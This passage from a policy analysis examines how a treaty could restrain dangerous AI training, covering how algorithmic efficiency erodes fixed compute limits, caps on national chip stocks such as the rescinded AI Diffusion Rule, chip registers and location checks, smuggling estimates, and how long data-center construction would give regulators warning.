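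Governments must also know where the chips are, and the monitoring has to withstand tampering by the states that own them. If the monitoring failed, states could still switch their chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they were off, but they would lose the AI services that the treaty was supposed to preserve.

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. Three of the reversible ones are political: states refuse inspections, fail to enforce the rules or give in to pressure from AI companies. The fourth is tampering with the monitoring. Those that are difficult to reverse include a society's dependence on AI.

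The five that are almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or software that people can copy. They are more efficient training methods, new approaches that need far less training, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of models that can survive and spread without human help. The main obstacle to a treaty today is probably that governments refuse to accept inspections, but they could change their minds. Meanwhile, researchers keep publishing more efficient methods, and a later agreement could not withdraw them.

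## How algorithmic progress wears down a fixed compute limit

A limit of 10^24 FLOP stays at 10^24 until somebody changes it, but developers keep finding methods and training data that get more ability out of each FLOP. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes M times the limit to train today, and that the requirement falls by a factor g each year. A developer could then train it without breaking the rule after t years, where

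$$t = \frac{\ln M}{\ln g}$$

The table tracks a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the figure in the draft treaty, over five years. It assumes, for illustration, that training a model with the dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, so M is 100. The last column gives the time until 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unregistered, could do that training within a year.

| Yearly fall (g) | Hundredfold margin lasts | FLOP needed after 5 years | 16 H100s could train it in a year after |
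|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 years | 3.1 × 10^24 | 8.6 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 4.1 × 10^23 | 5.5 years |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 10^21 | 2.6 years |
| 20× | 1.5 years | 3.1 × 10^19 | 2.0 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.3 × 10^17 | 1.5 years |

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute limit fails in two stages. First, lawful runs in monitored data centers become dangerous. Then, some months or a year or two later, runs on unmonitored clusters do too. Starting with a stricter limit adds little time. A limit ten times lower adds 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, one year at 10× and less than seven months at 60×.

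According to Barnett, published estimates of g range from 3× to 60× a year. Progress can't continue at 60× a year for five years, because a single H100 could then train the dangerous model in about four minutes. But it might continue at that rate for one or two years, which is as long as the limit would last.

### How researchers estimate the rate

Nobody can observe g directly. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, Anson Ho describes two ways to estimate it. One is to pick a test score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. The other is to fit an equation relating compute, ability and time to many models at once. Both methods have limited data, because developers often don't publish their training compute and most tests soon become too easy to compare models over many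 years.

Ho and several colleagues set the usual baseline in 2024 by applying the equation method to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy fell about 3× a year, halving every eight months. But their equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. If the developers with the best methods also have the most compute, the equation can't separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill made this criticism in 2025, and Ho calls it potentially devastating in the Epoch AI review.

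A later estimate uses test scores instead of text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of ability. They then assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here k measures how much ability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. A developer content with the same ability could therefore cut compute each year by

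$$g = e^{\Delta b / k} = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The weakest part of the estimate is k, which comes from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives a g of about 4×, and using the Llama 3.1 models alone gives about 20×.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty. Scher tracked the least compute that models from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each of twelve levels on an index of ten tests. That compute fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level and 57 a year on a weighted average, rounded up in the title. One pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba fits the higher figure fairly well. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the compute, which works out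 at about 40× a year.

The trouble with this method is that a few odd models can set the trend. The twelve levels gave anything from 2× to about 30,000× a year. At the level with the most extreme result, xAI's Grok 3 arrived first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute. Nobody invented that much better methods in a week. (Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B from the data lowers the weighted average to 44× and leaves the median at 16×.)

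A commenter who thought the method unreliable also objected that newer models are more closely tuned to the tests and more often reason at length during use, which saves training compute but requires more compute for inference. But the commenter disagreed with Scher more about the method than the forecast, expecting the compute needed for one particular score to fall about 13-fold over the following year, compared with Scher's 20-fold.

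*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) also lists three lower estimates, of about 3× to 4×, including one by Amodei, although one of the three is based on the price of running models rather than on training. Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI review is 10×, a personal judgment based on the published estimates and scattered evidence about post-training. Ho says it might change from day to day.

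| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 baseline | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models on 38 tests | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher, overall view | Catching up with earlier models | 20× | 2–200× |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measured how fast later developers, who can often train on the earlier model's output, catch up with an ability that somebody has already shown. That is the right rate for abilities that existing models have. If a ban prevents a dangerous ability, there is no earlier model to learn from, so the compute needed for that ability probably falls more slowly. A regulator could reasonably plan on about 10× and check whether the rule would still work at 20×.

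### Gains that appear only in large runs

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this on small models of up to 29 million parameters. They removed improvements one at a time and found that most saved less than half the compute. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer was 8 times as efficient at one level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, which took more compute to reach.

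Their results, extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, the size of typical notable models in 2023, imply a total efficiency gain of 3,360× since 2012, or 2.1× a year. Two changes, the Transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data, account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and the benefit of both depends on the size of the run. In very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, better methods improved efficiency by only about 20×, less than the improvement in chips over the same decade.

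The obvious weakness is the extrapolation from tiny experiments to full-sized models, which Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version, put at about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, and Ho thinks improvements in data may explain much of the progress.

If they are right, some of the apparent yearly progress in methods comes from larger runs, and it would stop if a treaty froze the size of runs. But a freeze would not undo the gains already made. The draft treaty's cap is almost 80 times the compute at which they calculated the 3,360× gain, so a developer working just under the cap would keep all of it.

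### Who reaches the ability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model each year.

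Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a dangerous ability costs $1 billion today and that the cost falls tenfold a year. A company with $10 million could do it two years from now, and a small group with $100,000 could do it in four. The richest developers would have had the ability from the start and would by then have something better. Pilz and colleagues think this order offers some protection, because large developers encounter the danger first and governments can prepare before others catch up, perhaps with defensive tools built on the stronger models.

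Under a ban, the access effect increases the number of potential violators. They also need fewer chips each year, so monitors have to watch more and smaller sites and handle more false alarms. Falling chip prices don't loosen a limit counted in FLOP, but they make this worse by letting more people afford to break it.

The performance effect is a problem even if everyone obeys the limit. A developer who trains at exactly the permitted size gets a more capable model every year, and eventually gets a dangerous one without committing any violation for inspectors to find.

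A cap also removes most of large developers' lead. At about $1 million a run, thousands of organizations could afford to train up to the draft treaty's cap, and the richest company could go no further. Any of them might be the first to reach a dangerous ability, and there could be very little time to prepare defenses. Secrecy might preserve some of the lead. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that companies can keep efficient methods to themselves, which would slow everyone else but not stop smaller developers from catching up in the long run.

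### Whether a ban would slow progress

Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. A ban would stop developers from getting the gains that come with larger runs. It would also make good ideas harder to recognize, since a method that excels in a large run can look ordinary in a small one.

Past discoveries suggest a weaker effect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) listed 36 improvements that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the experiments in each original paper. A cap at the compute used for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. A cap of 8 H100s per researcher or company would have had about the same effect, and both caps are stricter than the draft treaty.

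All the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could repeat in a day. Yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was by far the most valuable algorithmic change of the decade.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, later full-scale checks and anything companies kept secret, so these discoveries took more compute than the totals show. But researchers with less compute would presumably waste less of it. The compute used in these experiments rose about 2.5× a year. If that continues, a typical improvement will take 10^24 FLOP to develop by 2028, and a cap would then hinder this research much more often.

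*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises another doubt. Developers may have found so many methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work at the permitted size.

A limit on the size of single runs also leaves a lot of compute for experiments. A company with 100,000 H100s could do about 1,500 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year, each just within the cap. The draft treaty would require approval for these runs, so its effect on g would depend more on how often officials refused approval than on the cap.

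### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems do more of the research, g could rise even while the size of training runs stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this feedback would have to be to accelerate progress without any growth in training compute or human staff. A strict treaty would create a similar situation.

They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built with the method of Ho and colleagues. One more point takes roughly 15 percent more training compute, or an equivalent improvement in methods. Each point therefore has to make research about 15 percent more productive to pay for the next. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when AI tools gave little clear benefit, so the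 gain per point was

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

By this estimate, the feedback is about 60 percent as strong as it would need to be to sustain the pace of progress on its own. Under a complete freeze on compute and staff, methods would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the paper acknowledges, which would make the feedback even weaker. But 9 percent is an average over a period when the effect was growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

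The paper's reassuring answer also depends on its 2024 baseline, which takes g to be 3×. With Epoch AI's 10× and everything else unchanged, the required gain falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the estimated 9 percent is more than enough.

Limited compute could still hold back the feedback. AI systems doing research need chips for experiments, just as human researchers do, and some of their discoveries may help only in training runs larger than a treaty allows. A ban would most likely lower g at first. How long g stayed lower would depend on which AI systems people were still allowed to run, and the draft treaty permits all existing ones.

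### Moving the limit

A government could account for algorithmic progress by writing a law that lowers the limit each year by a factor s. A margin of M then lasts ln(M)/ln(g/s) years, as long as the true yearly rate of progress, g, is larger than s. If officials plan for 3× and the true rate is 10×, a hundredfold margin lasts 3.8 years, compared with two under a fixed limit. If they plan for 10× and the true rate is 3×, the limit tightens each year by more than three times as much as necessary, and the excess restricts only harmless models.

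Lowering the compute limit on a schedule soon makes it unenforceable, because inspectors would have to look for individual chips. One H100 can do about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP falls below that in less than two years if it drops tenfold a year, and in less than four if it drops threefold a year.

No existing law lowers its compute threshold as algorithms improve. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act has no formula for updating its threshold, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP. A limit meant to stop a fixed ability has to be lowered over time, because better algorithms can reach that ability with less compute.

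Instead of following a schedule, officials can test the best models trained within the limit and lower the limit when those models come close to being dangerous. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early plan for a worldwide moratorium, acknowledged that its monitoring would have to adapt to better methods. Officials who rely on tests don't have to predict g, but they do need a buffer for their own delays. If they take D years to notice the problem and R years to change the rule, the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls by a factor of g^(D+R) in the meantime. For a total delay of six months, that factor is 1.7 if g is 3, 3.2 if g is 10 and 7.7 if g is 60. The limit has to stay below the danger level by at least that factor, because lowering it afterward does nothing about a model that already exists.

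Test results can also mislead officials about the trend. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress, and their method usually detected it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. An automatic cut triggered by such a signal would often penalize developers needlessly, so officials would need a second source of evidence, and a larger buffer to cover the time it takes to get it.

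Using both approaches makes up for some of the faults of each. A modest scheduled cut lowers the limit even if officials are slow to act, and regular tests show when the schedule is wrong. Neither approach helps once the limit is too low to enforce.

### Restricting research

Only limits on research would reduce g. Barnett argues that governments would probably need such limits if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. He would restrict only work that raises general ability. He also suggests that officials keep track of researchers and interview them regularly.

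Critics doubt that anyone could enforce limits on algorithmic research. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that some improvements need little compute and would continue under even the strictest hardware controls. It also says that governments rarely try to monitor or steer such research, largely because of political and practical obstacles. Satellites can't detect an idea for a better training method, and researchers can move to a country that refuses to cooperate.

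Part of the reply is that people can notice activity that satellites can't detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well, and note that both have strong precedents. Barnett adds that relatively few people can advance the leading methods, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might struggle to hide their absence.

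This argument is fairly convincing for a large secret program but much less so for three people with a few chips. It also depends on the researchers being human, since there is nobody to interview if AI systems can do the work.

Freedom of inquiry would remain a concern even if enforcement worked perfectly. Regular official interviews with scientists about their ideas would be a serious intrusion, and a government could misuse them against people it dislikes. The research also has many harmless uses. A quarter of the improvements in Barnett's 2025 list took almost no compute to develop, often because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Faster arithmetic helps a model that reads medical scans as much as one that could design a weapon, so it is hard to write a rule that restricts only the dangerous uses.

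Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay benefits as well as risks, and thinks the delay is probably worth it. People who consider the danger remote will disagree, and data on g can't settle that. A milder rule would restrict only large experiments, which already need official approval under the draft treaty, and leave theory, publication and small experiments alone. Most researchers would then never have to deal with inspectors. But if Barnett's list is a guide, at least half of the improvements would still happen.

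## Limits on chip stocks

Better training methods reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model. A violator with more chips can do that computation faster. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days, while 1,000 would need about eight years.

Suppose, as in the invented chip example, that governments need 4 months to notice a forbidden run and 6 more to stop it. If a ban on training leaves one owner with 100,000 chips, the run takes about 1 month. The margin is then about 1 − 4 − 6 = −9 months, meaning the run would finish about nine months before governments could stop it. With 1,000 chips, the margin is more than seven years, and a violator who wanted to finish sooner would first have to get more chips. So a ban on training that leaves large chip stocks with their owners gives almost no warning and relies mostly on the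 owners' fear of punishment.

As training methods improve, a limit on stocks wears down just as a limit on training does.

### A cap on national stocks

The United States came close to capping most countries' chip purchases in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have let 18 close allies buy unlimited advanced chips and kept a ban on sales to China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. Every other country would have had a fixed allowance through 2027.

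The allowance was 790,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the allowance was

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 49{,}900 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

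CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gives the figure as 49,901, at a cost of roughly $1.25 billion.

A White House (2025) fact sheet lists several ways to get more chips. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its allowance. An approved company could buy up to 320,000 chips, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no license. Neither kind of purchase counted against the national allowance. The table shows how long each stock would take to complete a training run if its owners used every chip on it at 40 percent of peak speed.

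| Stock | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's yearly exemption | 1,699 | 4.7 years | 17 days |
| National allowance | 49,901 | 2 months | 14 hours |
| Allowance with a security agreement | 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| One approved company, end of 2027 | 320,000 | 9 days | 2 hours |

According to CSIS, the rule aimed to keep the capped countries at least a generation behind the leading models, which the rule placed at 10^26 FLOP. The chip allowance alone could not have done that, because a country could have used it to reach 10^26 FLOP in two months. But a country's chips belong to many owners, and someone would have had to persuade or force them to pool their chips. The rule also restricted training the largest models on rented chips. The cap was still far too high to give enough warning, since its margin would have been about −8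 months with the same ten months for detection and response.

The allowance would have permitted the same total computing power as chips improved, though CSIS also argues that it would have shrunk, because 50,000 H100s are equivalent to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. A capped country would have fallen further behind countries that could keep buying, though better training methods would have let it do more with its allowance each year.

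The exemption for small orders was a larger loophole. It applied to each buyer in each calendar year, according to the rule issued by the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025). Ten shell companies each ordering 1,699 chips a year from 2025 to 2027 could have imported about 51,000 chips, more than the whole national allowance.

These limits were never tested. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS told enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement.

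### Objections and defense

Nvidia had attacked the rule as soon as it came out, partly because it would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". That complaint was mostly wrong, because outside the embargoed countries the rule exempted chips that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centers. The commercial objection was stronger. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States, and the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that American chipmakers would give up strategic markets.

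The rule capped chip exports to 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, including Poland, Greece and Portugal. Members of the European Parliament objected that it split the EU's single market, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

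The immediate harm would have been small in some of these countries. Poland had only about 5,000 advanced chips, a tenth of its allowance, mostly in universities and research centers, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), an analysis by the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM. The institute worried more that 50,000 chips would be too few to build a leading model in the long term.

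Malaysia had more to lose. CSIS cites a projection that the country's data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 of those megawatts. One aim of the rule was to stop Chinese companies from using chips in other countries, so some of Malaysia's loss would have been intended.

Anthropic defended the rule in *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), arguing that Chinese buyers set up shell companies in third countries faster than American officials can blacklist them, so a ban covering only China would not keep chips from them. Anthropic wanted the exemption for small orders cut, since a buyer could use it to get 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, and resell them. It also warned that delay would lead buyers to stockpile chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese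 AI developers, and Nvidia sells the chips, so both had a commercial interest in the rule.

CSIS raised the objection that matters most for other chip limits, which is that countries that resent a cap can look for chips and models outside American control. A cap enforced through one country's exports lasts only as long as buyers have no other suppliers. An agreement that set the same limit for everyone would cause less resentment, but the Diffusion Rule was never meant to set equal limits, because its purpose was to preserve an American lead. The rule is a precedent for counting chips by country, but a poor guide to persuading countries to accept a cap.

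### Why chips can be counted at all

Counting the chips is feasible because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the processors. Scher and Thiergart estimate that an inspectorate would have to watch fewer than 20 factories.

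Building a chip factory takes years, even in the open. TSMC had decades of experience and ASML's full cooperation when it broke ground on its first factory in Arizona in 2021, and the factory reached volume production in late 2024. A secret builder would have less experience and less help from ASML, so the count of newly made chips should remain fairly reliable for several years.

The main exception is China, which makes its own AI chips and would have no reason to report them to an American register. In April 2025 Anthropic thought these chips were well behind. Only about 20 percent of Huawei's leading Ascend 910B chips were free of defects, and its newer 910C did half as much arithmetic per watt as Nvidia's GB200. Sixteen months later, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese chips dominated the Chinese market. A worldwide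 limit would need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

### Keeping track after the sale

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them in whole units, which avoids measurement error. Factory records show how many chips have been made. A register lists each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners report every chip they sell or scrap. Inspectors visit and check the serial numbers against the register. A chip counts as missing if it left the factory and is neither at its listed location nor verifiably destroyed.

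Chips already sold are the weak point, because someone has to take a first inventory of them. Scher and Thiergart would start with owners' declarations, check them in person, and install cameras so that declared chips could not be removed unnoticed. This needs no new technology, but the owner's government must let the inspectors in. The amount of work also depends on the threshold for registration, which the draft treaty would set just above 16 chips.

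Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a coded question, the chip answers with a secret key that only it holds, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes t seconds puts the chip within a distance d of the server:

$$d \le \frac{300{,}000 \text{ km/s} \times t}{2}$$

For example, if a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. It cannot be in China, because even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore.

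A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer, so network trouble causes false alarms rather than missed smuggling. To fool the check, a smuggler has to steal the secret key and put it in a machine that is still in Singapore, and Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem.

An easier way to cheat is to claim that a chip has broken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a register covers a million chips and 2 percent of them stop responding each year because of ordinary faults. Inspectors working remotely could not tell those 20,000 chips from 20,000 stolen ones, which could complete 10^26 FLOP in five months. The inspectors would have to ask for the broken chips and count them.

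Location reports also don't reveal what a chip is computing. Meters on the chip that count FLOP could do that, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. By then chipmaking may be less concentrated, and some makers might refuse to install them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think existing chips may be too insecure for such features and might need replacing. They would also rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying, which governments could begin at once. Nobody knows how well those methods would work against a state that chose its accomplices carefully.

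### Tracking chips or searching for data centers

Inspectors could instead look for the buildings that hold the chips. Satellites can find the largest sites, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can reliably find the smaller ones. A violator could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 and train across all of them. They argue that a government could easily afford this even if it made the run 30 percent more expensive.

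Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centers already have more than 10 megawatts, and a state could also use a naval reactor. Newer chips make sites easier to hide, because the amount of computation per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. After three years at that rate, a site with the same computing power would need only about 1.5 megawatts.

A search for data centers would also cover many sites that have nothing to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, more than 80 percent of data-center power went to other uses, and some buildings held classified government networks. Inspectors who got inside would end up looking for AI chips anyway. Scher and Thiergart would monitor both data centers and chips, but they put more trust in monitoring chips.

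The argument is convincing for chips that inspectors have tracked since they left the factory, because a state can hide 5,000 chips in an ordinary building only if nobody is tracking them. The argument is weaker for the next few years, because so many chips are already untracked, and searching buildings may be the only way left to find them.

### How many chips are missing

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If one developer had them all and they were all H100s, 10,000 chips would take almost ten months to complete 10^26 FLOP, and 140,000 would take three weeks. The low end of the range would be a nuisance, but the high end would be enough to defeat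 most limits by itself. The estimate covers only one year and one country, and it excludes undisclosed chips held by legal buyers.

Criminal cases do little to narrow estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China. Anthropic cites a South Korean company that shipped 53,000 banned American chips there between 2020 and 2023. They were worth $12 million, or about $230 each, so they were not comparable to H100s, which cost around $25,000 each. A case in Singapore, over servers that prosecutors say may have gone to DeepSeek, involved $390 million, enough to buy at most about 16,000 H100s. These cases show that large smuggling operations exist, but they don't show what share of the trade reaches court.

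### Sales to China and the tracking bills

For much of 2026, American policy allowed far more chips into China legally than the smugglers are thought to have taken there. A rule from BIS (2026) let officials approve sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. The H200 is as fast as an H100 at arithmetic but has more memory. China could buy up to half as many of each model as American customers had bought. By the estimate of CNAS (2026), Americans had bought 85 percent of two million H200s, so China's limit was

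$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 0.85 \times 0.5 = 850{,}000$$

That many chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three and a half days. A cap set as a share of American purchases can preserve an American lead, but it doesn't preserve warning time, because the cap rises whenever Americans buy more.

In July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. James reports that each company's American license was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

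On November 17, a day after the US government issued new export rules, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia could change its decision again, and as of early December officials could still approve H200 sales.

Congress may settle part of the question. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill. One would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell series, the generation after the H200. None of the three had become law by December 5, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

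The Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to check where their chips are, was one of three bills negotiators were considering for the package in November. Exporters could comply through inspections, companies' own statements or location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March the Semiconductor Industry Association had called such tracking "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

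The bill would build only part of a register. In the version that a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose the method. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so owners could move chips before the auditors came. The requirement would apply only when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so chips in the United States and chips already abroad that stay with their owners would remain untracked.

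### The cost to harmless users

A limit on chip stocks almost inevitably restricts harmless uses too, because the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model, simulate protein folding, forecast weather or answer customers' questions. The Diffusion Rule addressed this by exempting small orders. According to the White House, the exemption covered the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations. Shell companies could have used the same exemption, but lowering the threshold to stop them, as Anthropic suggested, would have required more laboratories to apply for licenses.

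How much a cap hurts depends on what people do with AI. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token. If chips running it reach 10 percent of their peak speed, a national allowance of 49,901 H100s could produce about 2 trillion tokens a day. That would serve more than 200 million people if each used 10,000 tokens a day, roughly a few long conversations. But an AI agent that works all day might use 10 million tokens, and the same chips would support only about 200,000 such agents. A cap that seemed generous when people mostly chatted with AI could seriously limit a country's economy, even if nobody there wanted to train a model.

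Chips that can run models but not train them would remove much of this conflict, since governments could leave them uncapped. Some inference chips already lack operations that training needs. Scher and Thiergart think a capable state could probably get around that, for example by running the missing steps on other chips, and that chips able to resist such workarounds would take at least two years to develop and might be impossible. Inference-only chips would be more useful within a country, where a company that tampered with them would risk its own employees reporting it.

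## Limits on data-center construction

Chips can't train anything without a building that has enough electricity and cooling. Large data centers usually take more than a year to build, and satellites can observe the construction, so they could reveal a violation of a construction ban before the chips start running. In November 2026, American voters backed local restrictions on data centers in nearly every ballot on the subject, though mostly for reasons unrelated to dangerous training.

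### From cleared land to a working site

Epoch AI records three milestones for each large site it follows: when work on the land begins, when the site first shows signs of drawing power, and when it reaches one gigawatt, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). One gigawatt could supply around a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the first work on the land to one gigawatt.

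The one-year figure was a projection by xAI, now part of SpaceX, for its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis. By late November 2026 Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts for its chips and servers, according to Epoch AI, and cooling and other equipment would take the total past a gigawatt. It held chips equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, fewer than the 1.4 million Epoch AI had forecast for 2026.

Most projects are slower. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months, some of which passes before anyone clears the land. Getting electricity can take longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an average wait of four years for power in the United States.

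Builders can save time by bringing in their own gas turbines, as xAI did for the first Colossus data center in Memphis. Reusing an existing building also saved time there. According to the investment firm BOND, xAI turned a former Electrolux factory into a working data center in 122 days.

The table subtracts 4 months for detection and 6 for response, the same figures as in the invented chip example. It leaves out the training run, which would add at most a month on sites this large.

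| Project | Construction time | Warning margin |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, in an existing factory | 4 months | −6 months |
| Colossus 2, to one gigawatt (projected) | 12 months | 2 months |
| Typical large data center | 18–30 months | 8–20 months |
| Slowest site in the 2025 data, to one gigawatt | 43 months | 33 months |

A violator would presumably rush construction, so a construction ban would give little or no warning of the violation, though it would give plenty of warning of a project built at an ordinary pace.

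A cautious regulator would also measure construction time until the first building opens, rather than until the site reaches one gigawatt, because large data centers open in stages. At Microsoft's Fairwater site, Epoch AI expected the first phase to open 18 months before the last. Epoch AI estimates that each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 147 megawatts. An average building there would hold the equivalent of roughly 130,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three weeks.

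### Estimating power from photographs

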